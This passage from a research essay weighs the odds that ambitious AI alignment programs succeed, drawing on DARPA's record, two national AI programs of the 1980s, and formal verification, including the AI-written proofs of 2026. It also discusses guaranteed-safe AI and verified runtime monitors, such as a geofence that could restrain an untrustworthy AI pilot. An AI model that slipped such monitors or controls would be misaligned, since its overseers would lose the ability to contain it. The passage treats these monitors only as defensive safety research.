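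Part of the explanation is that many of the 1991 programs weren't very risky. Half were insertion programs or consortia, and none was developing a large weapon system. Cheney and Van Atta call the years from 1988 to about 1996 atypical because Congress and the administration were pushing DARPA to support American industry. Of the six programs that hadn't transitioned, five were in basic or early applied research, the stage closest to an alignment moonshot. One of the six was still under way and might have succeeded later.

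The sample is also small. Even if 1991 had been a typical year, 12 successes in 18 would be consistent with a long-run success rate anywhere from about 44% to 84%.

A transition can also be a fairly minor achievement. Richardson and colleagues rated each one's impact as "significant" if the technology had only transitioned, "very significant" if it had widespread or important uses, and "disruptive" if it dramatically changed how a military service operates. Of the 12 transitions from programs started in 1991, four were very significant and none was disruptive, so 22% of all programs started that year had a very significant result.

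Richardson and colleagues also searched for transitions from other years. They found about 50 in the 1990s and at least 124 over DARPA's first forty years, or about three a year, leaving out classified work. They rated six as disruptive:

- the internet
- stealth
- the computer workstation
- large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically
- a long-range Army rocket system
- a network of linked combat simulators

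Six of the 124 listed transitions, or about 5%, were disruptive. If two-thirds of programs transition, roughly 3% of all programs started would produce something on the scale of a moonshot. The real share could well be lower, because poor records are more likely to omit minor transitions than disruptive ones. When Richardson and colleagues looked closely at the 1991 programs, they found that their earlier list for the 1990s had included only half of the transitions. If they had missed half in every decade, the estimate would fall to about 1.6%.

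This estimate could also be too low for a moonshot. Many DARPA programs never aimed to change how a military service operates, so the rate among those that did must be higher. A new technology can also take decades to show its full effect, which may be why none of the 1990s transitions had earned the top rating by 2001. Still, a few percent is a more relevant estimate for an ambitious alignment proposal than 67%.

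### Do 85% to 90% of DARPA projects fail?

Another, much more pessimistic claim is that 85% to 90% of DARPA's projects fail. It goes back at least to an August 2003 Los Angeles Times article. *DARPA's Bizarre Failures*, a blog post from the same day, reports that this share of projects "fail to accomplish their stated goals." Mother Jones attributes the figure to Tony Tether, DARPA's director at the time, but describes the projects as failing to meet their "full objectives".

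The two wordings could give very different rates. A program that met four of its five targets would have failed to meet its full objectives, but most people would call it a success. Neither account gives the number of projects, the period covered or the method used, so the figure is best treated as an experienced director's impression. Directors of an agency that prides itself on taking risks also have some reason to emphasize its failures.

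The figure doesn't necessarily contradict the 67%, because a program can miss its goals and still produce something the military uses. In the 1970s a DARPA contractor designed a rocket belt to let soldiers fly. The Army never fielded it, but its unusually efficient engine went into the Tomahawk cruise missile. Richardson and colleagues would count that as a useful transition, but anyone judging the program by its original goal would call it a failure.

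A program can also succeed technically without the military adopting its results. One of the 1991 programs developed diamond material for drawing heat out of electronics, and cut its price from $1,000 a carat to less than $1. But the military would have had to redesign most of its existing systems to use the material, and overheating wasn't a serious enough problem to justify the expense.

A count of goals met would be much more useful than a count of transitions to a funder who wants to judge programs by their stated goals. The 85% to 90% figure does not appear to be based on a count of goals met.

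### The driverless-car races

One of DARPA's best-known projects had a clear, public goal. In March 2004, DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle was fastest to complete a course of about 142 miles through the Mojave Desert within a time limit. Fifteen vehicles qualified. The best, from Carnegie Mellon University, got just over 7 miles before getting stuck, and nobody won the prize.

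DARPA doubled the prize and held a second race in October 2005, over a different desert course of 132 miles. Five vehicles finished, and Stanford University's won in just under seven hours. In the first race, less than 19 months earlier, the best vehicle had covered about 5% of its course, so anyone who scored the project then would have recorded a complete failure.

The teams' progress after 2004 is weak evidence that a moonshot that fails badly may be close to success. DARPA had already funded research on driverless vehicles in the 1980s, as part of an AI program called Strategic Computing, and sensors and computers had improved enormously since then. The teams could also test their vehicles in the desert as often as they liked, see exactly where each one failed and try again the next day, so they could learn much faster than fusion researchers can.

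The military fell far short of the goal Congress had set in 2000, that a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles should be unmanned by 2015. The clearest benefit was civilian. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, went on to start Google's driverless-car project, which became the taxi company Waymo.

### How much credit should the funder get?

Richardson and colleagues counted a technology as a DARPA success if the agency had played a substantial part in starting it, developing it or finding a military use for it. They didn't try to divide the credit for each success between DARPA and others. They asked, but didn't answer, whether the internet would have appeared at all without DARPA or would just have arrived a little later.

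DARPA probably made a real difference to the adoption of the M-16 rifle, because the Army had already rejected the rifle it was based on, the AR-15, in favor of a heavier weapon. DARPA had no part in designing the AR-15, but in the early 1960s it bought 1,000 of them for about $500,000 and had troops test them in Vietnam. The results helped to persuade the Pentagon to make a version of the rifle its standard M-16, although Defense Secretary Robert McNamara also had to intervene.

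It is harder to judge one of the 1991 consortia, in which Honeywell developed a new type of laser for sending data through optical fiber. By 2001 the market for such lasers was worth $10 billion a year. The program's manager said the technology had been on the verge of a breakthrough and that DARPA had pushed it through. If it was that close, someone else might have made the breakthrough soon afterward. But the manager also thought the laser might never have been developed if the program had started a year or two earlier or later.

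A fairer test compares the recipients of funding with similar people who didn't get it. The best attempt concerns ARPA-E, a US government energy research agency modeled on DARPA. *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy* (Goldstein, Doblinger et al., 2020) tracks 25 startups that received ARPA-E money in 2010 and compares them with startups that ARPA-E had rejected, startups funded by a related government program, and other similar clean-energy startups.

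The ARPA-E startups did better at patenting than all three groups. They also did better in business than the rejected applicants, judging by how much venture capital they raised, whether they survived, and whether they went public or were acquired. But they had no significant business advantage over the other clean-energy startups.

The comparison with rejected applicants probably overstates the benefit of ARPA-E funding, because the agency was trying to pick the best companies. Suppose 50% of funded startups attract private investors, compared with 25% of rejected ones. If 40% of the funded startups would have attracted investors anyway, the grants raised their chances by only 10 percentage points, and the other 15 points of the gap come from picking better companies. The comparison with similar startups reduces this problem, but researchers can't observe everything an agency's reviewers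 know about a company. With only 25 funded startups, the study could also have missed a moderate benefit.

The patent result is more encouraging, since ARPA-E exists to support new technology. But a patent shows only that someone invented something, and the business results suggest that inventing more didn't make these companies much more likely to succeed within about ten years of their founding.

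### Scoring the portfolio

How often DARPA programs meet their stated goals is unknown, since the only figure is the director's undocumented 85% to 90%. There is also no good count of how many programs finished on time and within budget. Short programs limit losses, but they can also end too soon. DARPA stopped one of the 1991 programs, a military radio called SPEAKeasy, two and a half years early without a sponsor to continue it, and the program's manager found one only by chance.

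DARPA as a whole has given the military much of what it wanted. Richardson and colleagues put the agency's spending over its first forty years at about $60 billion in 2001 dollars, roughly the expected cost of developing and buying one type of fighter, the F-22. Stealth and the internet alone could justify that spending, even if DARPA deserves only part of the credit for them.

But those two successes made up for many programs that achieved little. DARPA can tolerate a low success rate because it funds many programs and the best ones are worth so much. A funder who can support only one or two alignment moonshots would face the same low odds on each, and most likely none would succeed.

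## Two national AI programs of the 1980s

Between 1983 and 1993 DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on computer research, hoping to build machines that could see, understand speech and reason. It got the money partly because Japan had just started the Fifth Generation Computer project, and many in Congress feared American companies would fall behind. Both programs relied heavily on a theory of AI that most researchers later abandoned. This matters to a funder because some alignment proposals also assume that AI will work in a particular way.

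### Japan's bet on logic

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982, after three years of study and more than a hundred committee meetings. The planners expected people to use the computers of the 1990s largely for reasoning about stored knowledge. They also wanted to answer the complaint that Japan only copied foreign technology.

The planners based the whole project on logic programming. An ordinary program is a list of steps for the computer to carry out. In a logic language such as Prolog, the programmer writes facts ("Hana is Ken's mother", "Ken is Yuki's father") and rules ("a parent's mother is a grandmother"), and the computer works out that Hana is Yuki's grandmother. Each use of a rule is roughly one logical inference. The planners hoped that logic programs would also suit parallel computers, since many processors could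 apply different rules at once.

The technical goal was a prototype with 1,000 processors that could make 100 million to 1 billion inferences a second, according to JIPDEC's *Japan Computer Quarterly* (1993). Kazuhiro Fuchi, the project's head, described advanced machine translation as a typical use in *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems* (1987). MITI set the budget one year at a time. The total came to about ¥54 billion, or $417 million at the exchange rate in Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993).

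Researchers soon found that Prolog was poorly suited to parallel computing. It tries one rule at a time and goes back to try another when it reaches a dead end, which is hard to coordinate across hundreds of processors. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) describes the switch to a language in which the computer commits to the first rule whose conditions hold. The new language worked well in parallel but lacked the automatic search that had made Prolog attractive for reasoning.

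The hardware met its target. The project's research center, ICOT, built parallel machines with about 1,000 processors in total, and the American AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum reported a speed of 150 million inferences a second. ICOT's researchers also wrote a program that predicted possible verdicts in criminal cases and another that later solved some open problems in algebra.

### Overtaken by ordinary computers

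Feigenbaum found that the applications never got beyond demonstrations. The Japanese computer manufacturers that had supplied many of ICOT's staff grew disenchanted because the project produced little that their customers could use. Uchida (1994) reports in *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project* that a committee organized by MITI admired the research but thought companies couldn't turn it into products within a few years.

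ICOT's special machines had also lost much of their advantage. Its improved Prolog workstation made 330,000 inferences a second. In 1993 ICOT released a version of its parallel language for ordinary computers, which ran at 3.7 million inferences a second on a standard workstation from the American company DEC. In theory, about 40 of these workstations could have matched the 150 million inferences a second that had taken ICOT a decade to reach. Linking computers wastes some of their power, and speeds in the two languages aren't strictly comparable. But anyone could buy the DEC workstations and use them for other work too.

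Special hardware often falls behind ordinary computers because its makers sell too few machines to pay for frequent redesigns. If a special machine starts out ten times as fast as an ordinary one at a particular job and its design stays the same, ordinary computers that double in speed every 18 months will catch up in about five years.

Ehud Shapiro (1992), a computer scientist whose logic language had influenced the project, judged that ICOT had reached its technological goals but hadn't shown that logic programming was better than the alternatives. He thought people who needed the applications should have developed them. At the evaluation workshop he attended, some speakers called the heavy investment in hardware a mistake. Most of the speakers supported logic programming, which makes the criticism more convincing.

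Outsiders disagreed about whether the project's persistence was a strength. *Evaluation Report*, an assessment written for ICOT, praises the Japanese for keeping the same long-range goals for so many years. A New York Times story from June 1992, reprinted in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, argued that this persistence became a liability once the industry changed direction. Persistence got the machines finished, but it also kept hundreds of people working on hardware that few customers wanted.

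### DARPA's timetable

DARPA's program, Strategic Computing, cost $1,000,417,775.68, according to the agency's official accounts. The historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman give this figure in *Strategic Computing* (2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding.

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's main computing office, pictured the program as a pyramid. Shared services such as chip manufacturing were at the bottom, followed by better chips, faster computers and AI software, with machine intelligence at the top. He wanted to follow whichever research looked promising. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, believed that Congress and the armed forces would pay only for specific products. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, Kahn thought it was more or less futile to name those products in advance, but Cooper's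 approach sold the program.

DARPA promised a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage battles. All three were supposed to use expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules taken from human specialists. DARPA wanted a general-purpose expert system that it could adapt to each job. Existing expert systems had about 2,000 rules and ran 50 to 100 a second. The plan called for 30,000 rules running at 12,000 a second, according to *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book.

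Faster computers could run the rules more quickly, but people still had to write them. The 475 rules in MYCIN, a medical expert system, had taken 20 person-years to produce. At that rate, 30,000 rules would take more than 1,200 person-years.

| What DARPA planned | What happened |
|---|---|
| Self-driving vehicle | DARPA canceled it, though Carnegie Mellon kept a less ambitious research vehicle running |
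| Pilot's assistant | DARPA canceled it after getting some useful components |
| Battle management | The navy got two useful expert systems |
| Speech recognition and language understanding | Researchers met or beat the 1983 goals |
| Computer vision | Researchers fell well short |
| General-purpose expert system | Nobody managed to build one |
| Much faster parallel computers | They worked, but were very hard to program for most uses |

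When expert systems stalled, DARPA gradually changed Strategic Computing's goal from machine intelligence to computing speed and called the new effort "high performance computing". Computers eventually reached the new target of a trillion operations a second. Strategic Computing ended quietly in June 1993, and Roland and Shiman complain that it never received the critical review a $1 billion program deserved.

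### Breakthroughs on a schedule

Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing failed because its parts were never integrated. They contrast it with Apollo, whose managers could plan how to assemble a spacecraft because the components already existed or were within reach. DARPA was trying to schedule components that nobody had invented yet. The self-driving vehicle, for example, couldn't succeed without a breakthrough in computer vision. If an application needs three breakthroughs by a certain date, and each independently has a 60% chance of arriving in time, the chance of getting all three is about 22%.

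Poor management is another possible explanation. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management plan on the program, none of which lasted long, and budget cuts in 1986 and 1987 caused further disruption. *ARPA and SCI* argues that the managers made little difference, because expert systems didn't scale and the computers of the time were too weak for vision. Japan's Fifth Generation project supports this view. It had much steadier goals and management and met its hardware targets, but its applications fared no better. Even Roland and Shiman find it hard to see how DARPA's plan could have succeeded.

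Both programs also depended on the idea that machines could become intelligent by applying explicit rules. DARPA reduced this dependence a little by funding several parallel computer designs and a statistical approach to speech recognition, so it had other results when expert systems disappointed. Japan's project had fewer alternatives because its language, operating system, hardware and applications all relied on logic programming.

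### The case for the defense

Supporters of the Fifth Generation project point to the people it trained. The New York Times put the number at hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers, and Uchida reports that about 30 researchers from the project moved to major universities. The training was a real benefit, but spending $400 million on almost any hard computing problem would have trained many engineers.

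*Japan's technology policy* (Nakamura and Shibuya, 1996) argues that critics have misunderstood the project's goal, which was to do basic research for the world, not to make Japanese industry more competitive. MITI did give the software away, and people had downloaded more than 12,000 files by late 1994. But the project's ambitions went beyond basic research. In 1982 Shapiro described its ultimate goal as integrated systems suitable for "the major computer applications of the next decade", and those applications ended up running on ordinary computers. Fuchi himself acknowledged in 1992 that the project had "failed to achieve such grand goals".

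DARPA's supporters have a stronger case. A logistics program called DART helped the military plan transport for the 1991 Gulf War, and Roland and Shiman report a claim that DART alone justified everything Strategic Computing had spent on AI. *ARPA and SCI* quotes a bolder claim, attributed to DARPA's director at the time, that DART repaid 30 years of the agency's AI investment within months. The director was not a neutral judge, but even the more modest claim, if true, would make the AI research a good investment.

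DARPA also supported MOSIS, a service that manufactured chips designed by students and researchers. They could submit a design and receive a working chip within two months for a few hundred dollars. MOSIS already existed when Strategic Computing began, so the program only helped sustain and expand it.

### When other methods reach the goal

Several of the original goals no longer seem far-fetched. Waymo's driverless taxis carry passengers through American cities, and computers translate well between many languages. These systems rely heavily on neural networks, which learn from large amounts of data, rather than on rules written by experts. Deep learning has even replaced the statistical speech recognition that was one of Strategic Computing's successes.

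The goals were therefore achievable, but the planners chose the wrong method and expected results decades too early. A funder could reasonably score each goal twice, first on whether anybody ever reached it and then on whether the program did. Self-driving vehicles would count as a success on the first score, because of Waymo, and a failure on the second. The second score is the right one for estimating a new program's chances, since a funder who backed Strategic Computing in 1983 was paying for a vehicle by the early 1990s.

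DARPA still deserves some credit for the later success. *ARPA and SCI* calls the vehicles of the 1980s direct ancestors of DARPA's desert races, which led to Waymo. Today's translation systems are harder to trace back to the Fifth Generation project. Research on logic programming languages like the project's continues, and *GLP* (2026) presents a new one for AI, but current translation and conversation systems owe little to logic programming.

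### Scoring the two programs

The Fifth Generation project reached its stated goal for the prototype but not its larger goal of building a computer suited to the needs of the 1990s. Strategic Computing didn't achieve machine intelligence and delivered only one of its three promised applications.

MITI extended its ten-year project by a year, then spent another ¥2.6 billion on a two-year follow-on. MITI set the budget annually, so the project had no firm total to exceed. DARPA missed its deadlines for the vehicle and the pilot's assistant, despite spending about $1 billion.

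Japan gained some scientific prestige from its project but not the new kind of computer industry many people had expected. The American military got useful planning software and better speech recognition, but no self-driving vehicle.

Without the Fifth Generation project, research on parallel logic languages would probably have continued on a smaller scale, since British and Israeli researchers had already designed some. The project may have had its largest effect in the United States, where it helped DARPA win funding. Strategic Computing probably brought large parallel computers into use sooner. But Bowen, in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, wonders what would have happened if DARPA had spent the money on networking instead. Tim Berners-Lee was developing the World Wide Web during the same period with almost no funding.

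A funder of an alignment program tied to one theory of AI needs to estimate both the chance that the research will succeed and the chance that the theory will still apply when it does. Suppose a team has a 30% chance of completing a safety method for a particular type of AI within ten years. If developers have a 40% chance of still using that type by then, the chance of a useful result is 12%. The funder can raise the second probability by favoring methods that would also work on other types of AI. ICOT moved much of its important software to ordinary computers within two years, but it couldn't do the same for its hardware.

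## Formal verification and provable AI safety

Formal verification is the use of computer-checked proofs about programs and designs. Like the AI research programs of the 1980s, it relies on explicit logic, but it has had much more lasting success. It is the closest precedent for provable safety, which would extend such proofs from programs to an AI system's effects on the world.

### How a machine-checked proof works

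Suppose a programmer wants a program that takes two whole numbers, *a* and *b*, and returns the larger one. The specification has three conditions:

1. The result is at least *a*.
2. The result is at least *b*.
3. The result equals *a* or *b*.

The program is "if *a* ≥ *b*, return *a*; otherwise return *b*". The proof covers each path in turn. If *a* ≥ *b*, the program returns *a*, which meets all three conditions. Otherwise, *b* is larger and the program returns *b*, which also meets them. There are no other paths, so the proof holds for every input. Testing every input would take too long. If each number is 64 bits long, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible pairs, and a computer testing a billion pairs a second would need around 10²² years.

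Proofs about real programs are too long to check by hand. A person or an AI writes them in a formal language such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, and a small program called a proof checker checks each step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if an AI writes nonsense, because the checker rejects it and the AI can try again.

A formal proof shows only that a program meets its specification. Suppose a program is meant to return the larger of two 64-bit numbers. If the programmer forgets to specify that the result must be one of those two numbers, a program that always returns the largest possible 64-bit number will pass. Even the full specification leaves out how fast the program runs and whether anyone needed the larger number. If a hospital uses the program to choose between two drug doses and only the smaller one is safe, the patient gets the wrong dose even though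 the proof is valid.

### Three landmarks

seL4 was one of two projects that persuaded DARPA that researchers could verify software complex enough to be useful, according to *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017). It is a microkernel, the core of an operating system, which controls what other programs can do. It has about 10,000 lines of code and 480,000 lines of proof. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives 8,700 and 200,000, probably because those figures describe an earlier version. Designing and writing the kernel took two person-years. Proving it correct took 11 and improving the proof tools took nine, which together make up the often-quoted 20 person-years for verification.

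The main theorem is that seL4's code does what its specification describes, which rules out many of the memory errors that hackers exploit. The team also proved that the kernel enforces its access rules, that it can stop programs in separate partitions from interfering with each other, and that the compiled version behaves like the original code. The verified kernel is only slightly slower than a similar unverified one, taking 227 processor cycles to send a message between programs, compared with 206.

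The other project was CompCert, a compiler that translates C programs into machine instructions. Xavier Leroy, a computer scientist, proved that the translated program behaves like the original. The code and proof came to 42,000 lines and took three person-years. In 2011 John Regehr, a programming-language researcher, reported 325 bugs in C compilers, which his team had found by giving them randomly generated programs. The bugs in CompCert were in an unverified first stage and in the model of the hardware. The team tested CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no bugs in the middle stages, which the proof covered, although every other compiler they tested had bugs there.

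DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS) used formal methods to protect vehicles from hackers. At the start, professional attackers had six weeks with each vehicle. They found serious weaknesses in all of them and took control of a small quadcopter in flight. The researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code and proved, among other things, that it would discard any message without valid credentials. The attackers got another six weeks and all the source code, but couldn't break in.

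The next phase included a Boeing helicopter, the Unmanned Little Bird, which is large enough to carry two pilots. Its mission computer ran seL4 with two partitions, one for verified security-critical code and one for unverified software. This time the researchers gave the attackers full control of the unverified partition. The attackers destroyed the camera software during a quadcopter flight, but they couldn't escape from the partition or disrupt the flight of either aircraft. The helicopter flew with the new software 18 months earlier than planned.

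Few of the programs in the earlier cases faced such a direct test. But the rules excluded physical attacks, the researchers assumed that the hardware worked correctly, and an enemy could still jam the radio. The account of the program is enthusiastic, but DARPA staff helped write it, so it isn't neutral. Still, HACMS reached its stated goal of producing high-assurance software for vehicles, unlike DARPA's 1980s attempt to build a self-driving vehicle. One likely reason is that seL4 and CompCert already existed when DARPA committed the money. Roland and Shiman made the same point about Apollo's components.

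### What proofs used to cost

Fisher and colleagues compare eight verified systems, including these five. The effort for seL4 leaves out the nine person-years spent on tools.

| System | Lines of code and proof | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Quark web browser | 5,500 | 0.5 |
| certiKOS hypervisor | 20,500 | 1 |
| FSCQ file system | 24,000 | Under 5 |
| CompCert compiler | 42,000 | 3 |
| seL4 microkernel | 490,000 | 13 |

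The seL4 project was about 90 times as large as Quark and took 26 times the effort. The larger systems generally took more work, but size wasn't the only factor. Fisher and colleagues suggest two reasons why the seL4 microkernel was so much harder than the CompCert compiler. The first is that a correct compiler is easy to define, because the translated program has to behave like the original. Nobody can state concisely what a correct microkernel does. The second is that CompCert works in more than ten stages, each with its own proof, whereas a microkernel's parts depend heavily on one another. A general-purpose AI system would probably also be hard to specify and have interdependent parts.

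At seL4's rate of 11 person-years of proof per 10,000 lines of code, a program of 10 million lines would take 11,000 person-years. A 2006 study estimated that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods, so all of them working together would have needed more than two years to finish the proof. Fisher and colleagues therefore advised engineers to verify only the most important parts of a system. They also recommended writing the code and the proof together, because existing code was harder to verify.

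### How AI changed the cost

By late 2026, AI systems were verifying large amounts of existing code. Anthropic and its partner Theorem report in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of reusable code. According to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026), the proofs total 180 million lines. This is about 375 times as many as for seL4.

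The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding programs huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Claude turned the project's tests into specifications covering every input up to 64 megabytes, then proved that the programs met them. A typical program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET (2026). Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed, and prepared fixes.

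The guarantees are narrower than the number of lines suggests. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they cover 239 test programs running on a model of Linux and a RISC-V processor, a type that few laptops or phones use. Each proof shows that the test program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. It doesn't show that the library gives correct answers, so a calendar library that gave every year 400 days could pass. The proofs also don't cover any part of a library that the tests never reach. The seL4 proof is much stronger, since it covers what the kernel is supposed to do as well as what it must avoid.

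A Google team went further in November 2026 with *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026), which reports proofs about the unmodified code behind Signal, the encrypted messaging service. One of the proofs covers forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys still can't read earlier messages. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust. Reviewers therefore have about 250 times less to read, but a mistake in those 26,000 lines could make the guarantee worthless.

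Individuals can now attempt this kind of work too. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), a formal-methods specialist describes using AI to build and verify a complete system, from the application down to the chip design, in five weeks with ordinary consumer subscriptions. The specialist doesn't claim others would get the same result. AI can also handle very deep proofs. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude wrote a machine-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days.

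Researchers worked out the basic logic for proving programs correct in the late 1960s, but proofs about ordinary software took more than half a century after that to become affordable. The final drop in cost came from machine learning rather than from formal methods alone. A funder who had extrapolated from the cost of seL4 would have been far too pessimistic about later proofs.

Writing the right specification is still difficult. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that now that proofs are easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to specifications and models. They work for a company that sells verification, but observers with less at stake share their concern. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the field but isn't reassured to hear that a system is verified, because verified systems can still have bugs. *Toward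 Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that when researchers translate plain-language rules into formal ones, the results usually have correct syntax but often have the wrong meaning, and a proof based on a mistranslated rule gives people false confidence.

### The three parts of guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues divide guaranteed safe AI into three parts, which the UK's Safeguarded AI program set out to develop. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification in that model. Past projects are good precedents for some versions of each part, but not for the most ambitious versions.

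Every software proof needs a small **world model**. The library proofs used a model of a processor and an operating system. Engineers have also written models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, at least where they know or control the surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. A model fully audited by human experts would rank higher, and one proven to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics would rank higher still. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says such simplifications "remain challenging to construct".

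None of these projects produced a verified model of how people or economies respond to an AI system. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behavior could be both highly accurate and understandable, and note that it would amount to a human-level AI.

Engineers routinely write **safety specifications** for machines with narrow jobs, such as requiring a robot to avoid collisions or a drone to stay in a safe region. Specifying that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about borderline cases. Developers could instead require the chatbot never to give advice that it believes is harmful, but they would need a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed formal definitions of harm, but none of the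 landmark projects had to use one.

The **verifier** has the best record, but only on ordinary code. Neural networks are harder to verify because they have no readable steps to reason about. One property researchers can prove is local robustness, which means small changes to a particular input won't change the output. For example, they might prove that a network will still recognize a particular photo as a stop sign if every pixel changes in brightness by up to 1%. The proof wouldn't cover other photos or show that the original label was correct. Delegation Risk Framework's *Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems* puts the limit for properties of this kind at about a million neurons, and only in specialized cases. That figure is rough, but even a much higher limit would leave a large gap between proving local robustness and proving that a chatbot won't deceive anyone.

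Developers might avoid this problem by turning what the network has learned into ordinary code. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark gave what he called a toy example, a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool worked out the network's method and wrote it as a short program, and the researchers proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those that weren't in the training data. This approach may not extend to everything. In the Singapore report's example, a physicist can usually write down a method for steering a rocket, but not the one their brain uses to recognize their mother.

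Another way around the problem is to check what an AI system does and leave the network itself unverified. HACMS is probably the best precedent. In its last phase, researchers gave the helicopter a verified "geofence", a monitor that overrides any behavior that would take the aircraft outside a permitted area. It worked even against malicious software that a maintenance worker had loaded, and in principle it could restrain an untrustworthy AI pilot in the same way.

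*Toward Safe LLM Agents* likewise finds that monitoring a system while it runs is the most mature approach for AI agents, and the only one with demonstrated use in real products. But the guarantees from these monitors cover only the next step or the next few. Defining a permitted area is also far easier than defining harm.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

The main objection is that people can't model the world, or the harm an AI might do in it, precisely enough for a strong guarantee. Andrew Dickson argues this in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), using the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars as an example. Engineers proved that the landing software wouldn't fail because of bugs, but their proof didn't cover the physical landing or even the effects of a broken transistor. About half of Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes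 roughly 20% of the risk to software. Eliminating all the software risk would lower the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

Proving safety is harder still in biology. One proposal is for DNA-making machines that come with a proof that they won't produce anything dangerous. Dickson argues that to predict exactly what a new virus would do, researchers would have to simulate a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022 a leading team simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares the proposal to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

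Dickson also points out that a buyer who receives a valid proof can't easily tell whether it describes the machine they were sold, because the manufacturer might have made a mistake or hidden a back door. People who use a chatbot over the internet would find this even harder to check. The proof would have to come with continual inspections, which AI companies might refuse.

Dickson argues partly from base rates. In his view, a proof that a drone can't hurt anyone would be extremely valuable, so if such proofs were even remotely practical, there should already be examples. This is a reasonable starting point, but it can mislead when proofs are getting easier to produce. In 2024 someone could have made the same argument against proving security properties for existing libraries at scale, and two years later Claude did so for a hundred of them. But Dickson expected AI to help with writing proofs.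 His doubts were about models and specifications, and the 2026 results do little to resolve them.

Supporters reply that many useful guarantees don't require a model of everything. A commenter responding to Dickson says the proposals concern narrower questions, such as whether a DNA synthesis machine can make certain known pathogens. Checking an order against a list of those pathogens doesn't require simulating a human body. This is a good answer for known pathogens, but one of the main fears about advanced AI is that it will help people design new ones, which wouldn't be on the list.

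For human behavior, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a conservative model, which allows for a range of actions instead of predicting one. Suppose a robotic cart in a warehouse travels at 2 meters a second and takes one second to stop. The model assumes only that workers move at no more than 3 meters a second, in any direction. The cart and a worker can get at most 5 meters closer while the cart is stopping. If the cart brakes whenever anyone comes within 6 meters, it will stop before they meet, whatever path the worker takes.

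The guarantee fails if somebody sprints at 8 meters a second. To allow for that, the cart would have to brake when someone is about 11 meters away, and in a busy warehouse it might hardly move. AI agents face a similar tradeoff. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a study in which blocking most unsafe actions didn't reliably lead agents to complete their tasks safely. What people might do after talking to a persuasive chatbot also has no limit as simple as a top running speed.

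Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend including the model's own uncertainty in the guarantee. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a proof that covers *n* steps will hold in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one step a second and an ε of one in 100,000, the guarantee falls to about 42% after a day. With an ε of one in a billion, it is still about 97% after a year. But somebody has to justify the value of ε, and nobody knows how to do that for a model of society.

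Their boldest reply is that an AI system that can carry out complicated, dangerous plans must predict the world well, so models good enough for safety proofs must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because a model good enough to find one working plan may not cover everything that could go wrong, as a safety proof must. The AI's knowledge might also be spread through a neural network in a form that nobody can audit.

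Dalrymple and colleagues argue more convincingly that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a written model at least makes those assumptions visible. This is a good reason to build such models, but it doesn't make strong guarantees more likely.

### Scoring the sub-goals

| Sub-goal | Closest result | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Prove that a program meets its specification | seL4, CompCert | Good |
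| Contain untrusted software | HACMS | Good, but from one program |
| Verify existing software cheaply | Library and Signal proofs | Good, but only since 2026 |
| Keep a machine within simple physical limits | Geofence, robot controllers | Good where the model is accurate |
| Prove properties of neural networks | Local robustness, toy examples | Limited |
| Define harm in general | Theoretical proposals | None |
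| Model how people and societies respond to AI | Conservative models of simple behavior | None for the general case |

A funder can treat a verified sandbox or a limit on where a drone may fly as an engineering project with good odds. A guarantee that a general-purpose AI system won't cause serious harm also requires both of the last two sub-goals. Researchers have made so few full-scale attempts at either that a success rate of zero is little evidence about the true odds. The strong record of software verification is also of little help in estimating them.

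## Brain simulation, brain mapping and whole-brain emulation

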